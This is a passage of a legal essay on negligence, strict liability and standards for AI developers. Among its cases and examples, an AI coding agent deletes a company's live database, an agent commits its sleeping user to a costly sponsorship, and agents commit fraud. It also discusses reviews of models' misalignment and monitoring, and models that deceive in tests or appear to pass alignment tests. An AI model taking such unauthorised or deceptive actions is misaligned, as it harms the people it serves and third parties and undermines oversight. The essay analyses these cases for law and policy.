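Other parts of the complaints concern children's data, for which privacy statutes set fairly definite rules on consent. Iowa has added a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, after the intrusions into other organisations' systems. These are all allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on their merits.

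### Section 230 and the defences that matter

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so it protects social networks from most suits over their users' posts. OpenAI raised it in *Raine*, while Character.AI did not rely on it in its motion to dismiss *Garcia*.

The defence fits chatbots badly. Although a user supplies the question, the company's model composes the answer, and a company that helps to create content is not protected for it. A developer can reply that the model learned from other people's writing and sometimes repeats it. That argument might work where a chatbot quotes a web page accurately, but it would not have worked for the accusation against Walters, which appeared in no document that Riehl had given ChatGPT. Stan reports that courts have already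 rejected the defence for chatbots, though no federal appeals court seems to have settled the matter. The defence is also of limited use against complaints about design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a photo filter that displayed a driver's speed, because their complaint was about the filter rather than anything a user had posted.

Defendants have argued about duty, product status, speech, immunity and causation, but the table at the start lists no argument that a court lacks a standard for judging them. Some have only tried to change where or when the case is heard. In September 2026, for instance, a federal judge in California refused to pause a suit over sexual deepfakes made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, or to transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Where courts reached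 the question of care or defect, they used existing tests for publishers, for businesses that give customers information, and for cars.

This gives only moderate support to the view that manageability is not the main obstacle. A defendant that can argue it owed no duty has little reason to argue that negligence is unworkable, and a court that finds no duty may do so because it thinks negligence would be unworkable, as in *Peter W.* The most relevant ruling in Florida will therefore be the one on duty, particularly if the judge cites the difficulty of predicting violence as a reason.

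### Whether juries would agree

These cases leave room to doubt that juries will decide breach consistently. In *California Cases to Watch in 2026*, the lawyer Yaghoubtil said of suits over harm from AI, "This type of litigation has not been tested." That remains largely true of chatbots. Conway assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not have to decide what a careful company would have done. Cason and Rivers each decided a case without a jury. The settlements are even less informative, because a company may settle to avoid publicity, legal costs or an unfavourable precedent, whatever it thinks of the evidence.

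The Autopilot cases provide some evidence, but it is hard to interpret because the juries reached different results on different facts. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the jury cleared Tesla. The driver had been drinking, as Marquette University Law School points out, whereas the people hit by the Tesla in Key Largo were bystanders who had done nothing wrong. Two juries could sensibly apply the same test to those facts and reach different verdicts. One jury may also have disliked Tesla more than the other, and the verdicts alone do not show which explanation is right.

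Bloom's refusal to overturn the verdict is good evidence that jurors had something rational to decide, but much weaker evidence that another jury would have agreed with them. A judge who reviews a verdict asks whether reasonable jurors could have reached it on the evidence, so Bloom might well have upheld a verdict clearing Tesla too.

California could provide better evidence if Schulman tries a few representative cases first, as judges with many similar cases often do. Several juries would then assess the same company's decisions about closely related versions of ChatGPT, though their verdicts would still vary with the users' ages, illnesses and conversations. The eight attorneys general's cases may be easier to compare, because courts in eight states will consider nearly the same allegations about the same public statements. However, state consumer laws differ, and these courts will decide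 whether OpenAI misled people, which is an easier question than how carefully it should have built ChatGPT.

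## Judging the developer's care

Jurors deciding whether an AI developer was careless need something to compare its conduct with. Few will have experience developing AI, so they will depend mostly on what the lawyers present, such as a cost calculation, the practices of other companies, a statute, a technical standard or the developer's own promises. Judges have long worked with all of these and usually treat them as evidence of what reasonable care required, leaving the final judgment to the jury.

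### The Hand formula

The calculation comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed it, and sank with a cargo of flour. A tug's crew had mishandled the mooring lines, but the barge's attendant had also been ashore for 21 hours, and someone on board could have called for help in time. To decide whether the barge's owner should have kept a person aboard, Hand compared the burden of doing so (B) with the probability that the barge would break away (P) multiplied by the loss if it did (L). On this view a company is careless if it leaves out a precaution when

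$$B < P \times L$$

Hand concluded that the attendant should have been there during working hours, because the wartime harbour was crowded and tugs were constantly moving barges.

Suppose a developer's coding agent carried out ten million tasks in a year, and each harmful error cost somebody $60,000. For $2 million, the developer could have had a second model check every destructive command before it ran, which would have prevented 80% of the errors.

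| | One error per 200,000 tasks | One error per 400,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors in a year | 50 | 25 |
| Total losses | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| Losses the safeguard would prevent | $2.4 million | $1.2 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | $2 million | $2 million |
| Should the company have bought it? | Yes | No |

A court has to weigh the safeguard's cost against the losses it would prevent, which are smaller than the total losses. At one error per 250,000 tasks, the total is $2.4 million, but the safeguard is not worth buying because it would prevent only $1.92 million of that. The answer changes at one error per 240,000 tasks. Two juries could therefore agree on what the company did and what the law expects of it, but still reach opposite verdicts because they believed different experts about the error rate. Measuring errors this rare takes a great many test runs.

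Hand admitted in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that courts can hardly ever put numbers on these factors. Judges normally ask juries what a reasonable person would have done, and the lawyers argue about how likely and severe the harm was and how burdensome the missing precaution would have been.

The numbers matter much less when a precaution is cheap. Suppose that making the agent ask before any irreversible deletion would cost $300,000 and prevent 60% of the errors. The precaution would pay for itself unless errors were rarer than one in 1.2 million tasks, so the experts' disagreement makes no difference. The developer could reply that people buy agents to avoid interruptions, and that B should include their time. But if the agent asked once every ten tasks and each interruption cost the user fifty cents, B would rise to $800,000, and the precaution would still be worthwhile at either error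 rate in the table.

A cheap precaution also weakens the case for an expensive one. If the second model would catch the same errors as the confirmation step and a further 20%, catching that extra 20% would save at most $600,000, which doesn't justify spending $2 million. The plaintiff in a negligence suit chooses which missing precaution to complain about, so a well-advised rental firm would choose the confirmation step.

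### What other companies do

Many defendants would rather argue that they were no more careless than their competitors, for example because every developer sells agents that delete files without asking. Courts have refused to treat that as a complete defence since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's shipping cases. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts would have sent the tugs into shelter, but neither had a working receiver. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that going without one was common practice, and that the court weighed the price of a receiver against the value of the lost cargo. Hand wrote that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

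Custom still matters as evidence. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, expects the law to hold every developer to the techniques in common use, even those a developer did not know about. Developers would not have to adopt the latest research until it was well established in practice.

In cases about AI agents, custom is likely to help plaintiffs more than defendants. A handful of companies build the most capable models, and they compete hard on speed, so a practice they share may still be careless. But if four of the five leading coding agents ask before deleting a database and the fifth does not, the fifth agent's maker will find the omission hard to explain. Mark Walters lacked this kind of evidence in his suit against OpenAI.

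Hindsight is also a problem. Fathom, an advocacy group that wants independent experts to define reasonable care for AI, sympathises with the juror who has to decide whether a company chose the right tests ten years earlier, when the field was new and messy. By law, jurors must judge the company by what it knew or should have known at the time. This is difficult after a disaster, though dated records of what rival companies were doing then would help.

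### Should AI engineers be judged like doctors?

Following custom is a stronger defence for doctors and lawyers than it was in *The T.J. Hooper*, where it failed. In a malpractice case, jurors usually decide whether the professional departed from customary practice, and they are not allowed to decide that the whole profession should have done better. If there are several schools of thought, following a minority school is enough to meet the standard.

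In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) proposes three conditions for giving an occupation this treatment. Its practitioners must rely on subjective judgment because the field is an inexact art, their judgments must carry a high risk of bad outcomes, and society must depend on the service. Choi thinks ordinary software developers meet all three. People who build AI models clearly meet the second, but Choi doubted in 2024 that AI had become essential in the way other software had. Choi also expected deep learning experts to converge on common methods, which would make deference to competing schools of thought unnecessary.

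Choi therefore favoured strict liability for the time being. Later, courts could apply the malpractice standard to the parts of the work on which experts still disagreed, and ordinary reasonable care to the rest. By September 2024 Choi was more willing to say that customary care was "arguably" the better fit, because practices were changing so fast. The doubt about whether society depends on AI has also weakened since then, because businesses now let AI agents work on their essential systems.

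A malpractice standard would be quite manageable. Experts can testify about what developers do, which is easier than proving what they ought to do, and Choi notes that a jury could still condemn an obviously unacceptable practice without expert help. But the defendants' own field would set the baseline, and Roberts objected in *Rucho* to a similar arrangement, in which gerrymanderers would supply the criteria for judging their own maps. Medicine has many thousands of independent practitioners and a long record of results, while advanced AI has a few companies under commercial pressure to release quickly. *The T.J. Hooper* therefore seems the better precedent for AI developers.

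The rental firm might still want to call its claim malpractice because, as Choi points out, courts' usual reluctance to compensate purely financial losses does not extend to professional malpractice. The firm would then have to explain why Anthropic's engineers owed it professional care when it was never their client.

Sharma would go further and license AI engineers. They would train to a common standard, follow mandatory technical and ethical rules, and risk losing their livelihoods if they fell short. Choi had cited the field's immaturity and lack of consensus as reasons for caution, but Sharma replies that they are the reasons to create a profession. The best evidence for this comes from the early months of COVID-19, when developers produced hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing patients and predicting the spread of the disease. Some took four weeks from design to deployment. Reviewers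 later found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested the tools, and concluded that none was ready for patients, although hospitals were already using some.

A malpractice standard is well suited to catching errors as basic as those. Sharma's proposal is less convincing for the most advanced models, because a large team builds each one and an executive may release it over the engineers' objections. The proposal also depends on legislators, because a court could not set up a licensing system.

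### Statutes that require a published plan

Legislators can set the standard of care by statute. If a company breaks a safety statute, many courts treat the violation as carelessness in itself, a doctrine called negligence per se. The plaintiff must usually belong to the group the statute protects and have suffered the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. A speed limit is the usual example, and the rule limiting truckers' hours might have supplied a similar standard in *Carmichael* if Judge Kravitch had persuaded her colleagues.

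In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have imposed an express duty on developers to take reasonable care against critical harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A later California law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains models using more than a set amount of computing power must write and publish a safety framework. In it, the company must explain how it assesses and addresses catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators and takes account of recognised standards. The company must follow its own framework, report serious incidents to the state, and publish its reasons if it materially changes the framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

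New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) described the bill as requiring written safety protocols before release, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

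Neither law does much to help a plaintiff who relies on negligence per se. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A car-rental firm with missing bookings has not suffered that kind of harm. Failing to publish a document also rarely injures anyone, although the document might have warned them.

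The published frameworks are more useful as evidence. Suppose a company's framework promises to test whether its agents misuse passwords and keys before each release, and its records show that it skipped the test for the model that deleted the bookings. Jurors need no training in computer science to understand that the company broke its promise.

SB 53 does little to stop a company from promising less, because it lists the subjects a safety framework must cover but sets almost no minimum level of safety. The duty to explain changes does make it harder to weaken a framework quietly. Courts generally admit a company's internal rules as evidence and let the jury decide how much they matter, because companies would write weaker rules if every breach counted as negligence.

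### Technical standards

Standards bodies and government agencies also publish guidance on safety. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force, because American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice. That force is weak. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed reported decisions on technologies from railways to digital platforms. They found that complying with a standard almost never wins a case for the defendant, and that departing from one is rarely enough for the plaintiff to win. Their sample is fairly small and leaves out unreported cases, but the finding fits *The T.J. Hooper* well.

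According to Hurwitz and Lu, courts tend to ask first whether a standard would help the jury or mislead it. A standard may apply to someone other than the defendant. Workplace safety rules, for instance, bind employers, and lawyers regularly dispute whether those rules are relevant to judging the manufacturer of a machine that hurt a worker. In the deletion case, guidance advising businesses to keep separate backups would be good evidence about PocketOS but poor evidence about Anthropic. A standard may also have been written after the accident, or an expert may be unable to explain how it was developed.

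Hurwitz and Lu suggest that standards usually gain legal importance late in a technology's life, after years of accidents and shared engineering experience. People are writing AI standards before most of that experience exists, so a jury has less reason to defer to them than to an electrical code that electricians have revised for a century.

The best-known American example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is voluntary, and NIST describes it as neither a checklist nor an ordered set of steps. Choi observes that NIST lists broad aims such as safety, fairness and explainability, leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment", and concedes that experts do not agree on reliable ways to measure those aims. A jury could hardly use the framework to decide whether one error in 200,000 tasks was too many. But a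 jury could use it against a company that had never assessed the risk at all, because every version of good practice in the framework includes a risk assessment.

### The White House Accord and safe harbours

More specific standards may be on the way. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Accord had no dates until early December, when the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. There is no deadline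 for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

One purpose of the controls is to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That fairly describes what went wrong at PocketOS. A company that signed the Accord would struggle to convince a jury in 2027 that nobody could have foreseen such a failure.

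The Accord is much less useful for accidents that have already happened. It did not exist in April 2026, and federal rules of evidence bar a plaintiff from using a company's later safety improvements to prove earlier negligence. The plaintiff may use them to show that a precaution was feasible, if the company disputes that. Even for later accidents, a court will want to read the minimum standards before treating them as a measure of care, because the six companies will be writing them.

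Some legislators would like to give standards more weight than courts do. According to AI Frontiers, California's SB 813 would have created a safe harbour, protecting developers from liability if they complied with third-party standards. The European Union's AI Act does something similar in regulation, though not in injury suits. Hurwitz and Lu note that under the Act, a company that follows officially adopted standards is presumed to have met the legal requirements those standards cover.

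Kierans and colleagues suggest a different bargain, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what American nuclear operators must pay after an accident. AI developers could earn a limit on their liability by obtaining certification and documenting their risks thoroughly. The limit would encourage companies to take part voluntarily, but as Kierans and colleagues acknowledge, it would not make a disaster smaller, and victims or taxpayers would have to bear the losses above the limit.

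A safe harbour would be very easy for judges to apply, since they would only have to check whether the company had its certificate. Utah's redistricting statute was also easy to apply, but its tests rejected the map that gave Democrats a seat. The safe harbour's value would depend on the certifiers, who might compete for developers' business. AI Frontiers also warns of a shortage of qualified auditors and of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of safety. A presumption of reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut with evidence that the certifier had overlooked a cheap precaution, would keep most of the predictability with less risk. It would also be close to how juries already treat standards.

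### Outside experts review a developer

Juries in these cases will hear from experts, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recently provided an example of how experts judge a developer's precautions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues through a series of numbered claims that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Two of the claims are that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities and that the misalignment Anthropic already knows about carries little expected harm.

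In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

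In Hand's terms, P was low for reasons that had little to do with Anthropic's care. Nobody can sue for negligence over that alone, because negligence requires an injury. But Anthropic is on notice because of the review. If a more capable model later did serious damage while the same safeguards were in place, the plaintiff's lawyers would certainly want to use the review as evidence.

The review has limits as a model for court. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, and an expert witness would not normally work under such terms. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed only minor wording and some details of method after hearing the company's comments. A plaintiff's expert could examine documents that the court had ordered Anthropic to hand over, and Anthropic's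 lawyers could cross-examine the expert.

METR had much better access for a second review, in November, of whether AI was dangerously speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had set that threshold itself, and even well-informed outsiders could not say with confidence whether the models had crossed it. The August report also lists an updated version of the threshold among the changes to Anthropic's safety policy. A court that used company thresholds as its baseline would have to decide which version applied on the day of the accident.

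Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and when a model scores well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to pass. This makes the Hand formula very hard to apply to a catastrophe, because nobody has a defensible figure for P. The difficulty is smaller in the deletion case, because companies run agents on millions of ordinary tasks and can count the ones that go wrong.

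Liability may also discourage the research that would supply the missing evidence. Ramakrishnan warns that developers who fear lawsuits have a reason not to investigate new risks or publish what they find, even though society relies on them to discover those risks. Anthropic let METR criticise it in public, which created evidence that a more cautious legal department might have avoided creating. Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law cannot fix this alone and wants government bodies or independent experts to have the power to check developers' work before release.

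### Strict liability

If nobody can say how careful a developer should have been, a court could apply strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan cites two scholars who defend versions of this rule, Gabriel Weil in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* and Renee Henson, who would apply it to catastrophic harms from AI.

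Weil objects to negligence mainly because courts applying it examine precautions one at a time. The plaintiff has to name something the company should have done, and with a technology nobody fully understands, there may be no known precaution that would have worked. The careless act may have been releasing the model at all, but juries rarely examine that decision. A company that must pay for all the harm its model causes has to consider for itself whether to release it.

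Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because developers do not capture all the benefits of their models. Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $50 million, bring other people $200 million in benefits, and cause $100 million in harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent. Release would produce a net gain to society of $150 million. Under negligence, a careful developer would release the model and pay no damages. Under strict liability, it would pay for the harm and lose $50 million, so it would not release the model. The argument is strongest for models that companies give away, and weaker for a subscription product whose price reflects much of its value to users. Negligence also leaves victims uncompensated while others benefit, and the rental firm could reasonably resent that.

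Choi adds that strict liability works best when the developer knows how to prevent harm cheaply but needs an incentive to do it, and that liability is only a penalty when the developer doesn't know how. That last claim seems a little overstated, since a penalty may persuade a company to wait until it does know. But Choi is right that American courts have moved away from strict liability, including in product liability. Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make it easier to prove, by allowing a jury to infer carelessness from a sufficiently blatant malfunction of the model.

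Courts could adopt strict liability without new legislation by treating AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, as they treat blasting with dynamite. An activity usually qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. A judge would therefore still have to decide what reasonable care could achieve, but for the whole industry rather than for one developer. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a company that had shipped a toxic chemical by rail through the Chicago area, because careful handling could have prevented the leak. A developer would likewise argue that reasonable care could have stopped an agent from deleting a database. The case for strict liability is stronger for models whose developers admit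 that they do not know how to control them reliably.

Legislators could remove the need to judge the developer's care. AI Frontiers describes a Rhode Island bill under which a developer would have to compensate non-users harmed by its model if the model's conduct would count as negligent or intentional wrongdoing in a human. The developer's care would be no defence.

Under strict liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove breach but must still prove that the model caused the loss, which may be hard when a user, a deployer and another company's software were all involved. Setting damages can also require the estimates that strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary. Weil worries that a true catastrophe would bankrupt a company, leaving it unable to pay, and proposes extra damages in smaller cases that could have been far worse. Suppose an incident caused $1 million of harm but had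 one chance in 10,000 of causing $1 trillion. The expected harm from the larger disaster is $100 million, which a court could add to the award. If the chance was one in a million, the added sum should be $1 million. No expert can currently tell a jury which probability is correct.

Strict liability also covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), a logging company's blasting frightened the mink on a farm more than two miles away, and the mothers killed their young. The Washington Supreme Court accepted that the blasting had caused the loss but refused to hold the company strictly liable, because people regard blasting as dangerous for its flying debris and shock waves, not for the risk of frightening animals. Similarly, if a court treated advanced AI as abnormally dangerous because it might help to make weapons or escape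 human control, a firm that had lost a weekend's car bookings could still have to prove negligence.

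## Judging the AI system's own behaviour

In an ordinary negligence suit, the plaintiff must show what the developer should have done differently. That is difficult for someone outside the company, and it can seem unnecessary when the AI system's conduct was plainly wrong. If a chatbot urges a teenager to kill himself, most people will suspect carelessness before they know how the company tested it. Several scholars therefore argue that courts should start with what the system did. They disagree about what to compare its conduct with and how much the plaintiff must still prove against the company.

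### When an accident is evidence of carelessness

Courts already let juries infer carelessness from some accidents. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a man in the street. He could not say what anyone inside had done wrong, but the judges thought barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been negligent. Lawyers call this rule res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

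American courts use two versions of the rule. The plaintiff shows either that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, or that accidents of that type ordinarily happen because people in the defendant's position were negligent. Ramakrishnan thinks the second version suits AI better, because knowing who controlled a model does little to show whether its developer was careless.

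Many states have a similar rule for products. If the brakes of a new car fail on the way home from the showroom, a jury may infer that they were defective even if nobody can identify the defect. Ramakrishnan would bring a version of this rule into negligence law for behavioural malfunctions, meaning conduct by an AI model so plainly wrong that it can itself count as evidence of the developer's negligence. A case would run roughly as follows:

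1. The plaintiff proves what the model did and that it caused the injury.
2. The judge considers whether the conduct qualifies. It does if it closely resembled human conduct that would be seriously unlawful and injurious, such as a crime or an intentional tort (a deliberate civil wrong, such as fraud). Courts could also, or instead, count conduct that violated a clear safety expectation of users or third parties.
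3. If the conduct qualifies, the plaintiff has enough evidence of breach to reach the jury, even without an expert.
4. The developer can present evidence that it took care, and the jury may find for either side.

In a stronger version, the jury would have to find breach unless the developer proved that it had probably been careful.

Ramakrishnan reasons that an egregious malfunction usually happens because the developer either left out a precaution that would have revealed the danger or knew of the danger and released the model anyway. Most plaintiffs with such a case could eventually find evidence of this in the company's files, but the search is expensive and uncertain, so they may settle for less or never sue.

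The rule might have helped Mark Walters, who had no evidence of what a careful chatbot company would have done to prevent false accusations. But OpenAI would have cited its warnings to argue that nobody had a clear expectation of accuracy, and Walters would still have lost because he had no damages he could recover.

How likely it is that a malfunctioning system's developer was careless depends on how far care reduces the risk of malfunction and on what share of developers are careless. The figures in this table are invented.

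| Share of all tasks run by careless developers' models | Malfunctions per 10 million tasks, careful developer | Malfunctions per 10 million tasks, careless developer | Chance that a given malfunction came from a careless developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 50% | 8 | 10 | 56% |
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 53% |
| 10% | 8 | 10 | 12% |

A civil plaintiff must normally show that a claim is more likely true than not. In the last row, the malfunction is evidence of negligence that falls far short of that standard. Real developers may be close to that row for some kinds of misconduct, because nobody yet knows how to prevent that misconduct reliably. Ramakrishnan's second explanation is also weaker evidence of negligence than it looks, since a company may know of a risk and reasonably decide that a model's benefits justify it. The milder version of the rule allows for this, because the developer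 can explain its decision and the jury need not infer negligence, but the stronger version comes uncomfortably close to strict liability.

Another objection is that plaintiffs who can rely on the malfunction will stop investigating companies, leaving the public less informed about careless practices. Ramakrishnan replies that it would be unfair to make an injured person pay for an investigation so that others can benefit. Lawyers also have a reason to keep investigating, because proof of serious wrongdoing can increase damages. The Raine family's lawyers, for instance, allege that OpenAI rushed its chatbot to market over the objections of its own safety researchers.

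### Fraud by an agent

A malfunction is evidence that the developer breached a duty, but it does not help a plaintiff to whom the developer owed no duty. Suppose a user tells an agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent defrauds a stranger. The stranger probably has no negligence claim against the developer, even if the developer never tested for this, because the loss is purely financial. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender recover in negligence from accountants whose careless audit had led it to extend credit to their client.

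Ramakrishnan compares the developer with a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts giving market tips. The trader owes nothing to people who lose money by following the parrot's advice. Most people would see releasing an AI agent that commits fraud as very different, but existing rules on duty treat the two alike. The rules also fail to cover some other losses. For example, a shop's AI security agent might lock an innocent customer in, or a chatbot might sexually exploit a child and cause severe distress without physical injury.

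Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty to take care not to release agents whose behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. This duty is narrower than a general duty to avoid causing distress, which might have let users sue OpenAI for withdrawing GPT-4o, a model some had become deeply attached to. It also builds on wrongs that courts already know how to define.

*Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) offers some precedent for such a duty. New York's highest court allowed a claim that an investment bank had negligently supervised an employee who defrauded a third party, although the loss was purely financial. The majority emphasised that the bank knew or should have known that this employee might commit fraud. Researchers have seen models deceive people in tests, so developers have had warnings too. But the bank's warnings concerned one person, whereas a developer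 may know only that its models sometimes deceive, so a court could fairly ask for more specific evidence.

The new duty might not cover the car-rental firm in the PocketOS case, because a human engineer who deleted a live database believing it was a test copy would have been careless, but probably not a criminal. Ramakrishnan also suggests a duty based on clear safety expectations, which would fit the firm's claim better, because few people expect a coding agent to wipe a database that nobody told it to touch. However, that duty could expose a developer to claims from every business that depended on the lost data, which is the problem that led courts to restrict financial claims. The deletion alone also doesn't show whether Anthropic, PocketOS or the maker of Cursor was careless.

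### Comparing agents with human criminals

The comparison with human crimes draws heavily on *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues. They expect AI agents to become increasingly capable of acts that would be illegal if a human performed them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates their proposal that companies should design agents to refuse illegal acts, even when those acts would benefit the people the agents serve. Many employees would refuse a boss's order to forge an invoice because they would be personally liable, and a company that replaces them with software removes that check. The proposal would give agents legal duties without treating them as persons.

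Law-following AI is mainly a goal for designers and regulators, and Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would turn it into a test that courts could use in injury cases. Judges would take the baseline from laws they already apply to people. That answers Chief Justice Roberts's main complaint in *Rucho*, that judges had no legal norm for deciding how much partisanship was too much.

Two state laws already describe some AI conduct by whether it would be a crime if a human did it. According to Ramakrishnan's account of SB 53, California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model acting "with no meaningful human oversight" and either carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The version of New York's RAISE Act enacted in 2025 went further, covering unsupervised conduct that would amount to any crime in the state's penal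 law requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

These clauses suggest that legislators think the comparison makes sense, but they are weak evidence that courts can apply it, because they only specify which dangers companies should address in their safety documents and cover only very large harms. Judges would find California's list easier to apply than New York's wording, because they have much more experience deciding what counts as theft than deciding whether software was grossly negligent.

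### Can software be negligent?

Some scholars would make developers vicariously liable for their models. Employers are already liable in this way when an employee commits a tort in the course of work, even if they hired and supervised the employee perfectly. Vicarious liability for models would close the gap for fraud without a new duty, because the developer would be liable for the model's wrong.

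Ramakrishnan accepts that this could work for deliberate wrongs. If an agent hires a hitman to achieve a goal, a court can treat it as having acted intentionally without deciding whether it is conscious. Carelessness is harder to attribute to a model. Suppose a chatbot tells someone a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. If it made the answer up, a court might compare it with a professional who invents facts. But if it took the answer from a faulty database supplied by its developer, the court would have to decide whether the *model* should have trusted the database. The person who ate the mushroom has the same injury either way, and it makes more sense to ask whether the developer was careless.

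Focusing on the model can also reward the wrong precautions. A company might offer two chatbots on the same website. A user tells the first that she wants to die. A week later, she asks the second about tall buildings nearby, and it answers helpfully because it has no record of the earlier conversation. If each chatbot is judged separately, neither may have been negligent. But the company could have passed the warning from the first chatbot to the second, and under vicarious liability it would be better off for not having done so.

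A court could avoid asking what went on inside the model by comparing its error rate with that of human professionals, but someone would then have to choose the right humans and tasks. Vicarious liability also has limits that come from employment law. An employer usually isn't liable for what an employee does for purposes unrelated to the job, so a developer might escape liability if an AI agent sent to buy party supplies defrauded someone along the way. And once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it is hard to treat the model as the developer's employee.

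### The Reasonable Agent standard

A court could look instead for design features that a responsible developer would build into any agent. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard with four of them:

- *Constraint verification* means checking that an action stays within the limits the agent has been given.
- *Epistemic transparency* means making clear what the agent knows and what it is guessing.
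- *Runtime grounding* means confirming the plan with the user when circumstances change.
- *Forensic logging* means keeping a record from which others can later reconstruct what happened.

Yao pairs the standard with a way of dividing responsibility between people and software. A court would look in the log for the point where the agent departed from the task its user had authorised. One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He told the organisers he could not pay and, after they threatened to bar him, paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised the agent to contact people, but nobody had asked him about a sponsorship.

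If the user follows the AI system's recommendation, Yao looks instead to the law on professional advice. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao would consider both how authoritative the system made its answers look and whether the lawyers should have checked them.

A court could apply the four features fairly easily. The PocketOS agent seems to have lacked at least the third, since it deleted the data without asking anyone. But the features would work better as evidence of care than as a full test of it, because a developer could include all four and still do a poor job. If an agent asks for confirmation forty times an hour, its users will learn to click "yes" without reading, and a complete log doesn't restore deleted data.

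Under another proposal, called operational agency, courts would use features of the AI system as substitutes for the mental states they look for in people. The system's pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its ability to predict consequences for foresight, and its safety design for care. The first two do little to distinguish good conduct from bad, because an agent that books a flight pursues a goal and predicts consequences just as an agent that steals a credit card does. Courts would therefore have to rely mostly on safety design, which would bring them back to judging the developer's precautions.

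### A developer's own rules for its models

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. A jury could compare what a model did with what its developer said it should do. In the September 2025 version, for example, OpenAI told models working as agents to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy and to control side effects. If an OpenAI model had deleted PocketOS's database, jurors could have used those instructions instead of inventing their own standard.

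The comparison resembles a product liability rule. If a single bottle leaves the factory cracked, the manufacturer is strictly liable, however careful it was, because the bottle departed from its intended design. Arguably, a model that breaks the Model Spec has also departed from its intended design. Ramakrishnan doubts that the rule would apply to misbehaving models, because it is meant for flaws in individual items, whereas a model's bad tendencies are usually present in every copy.

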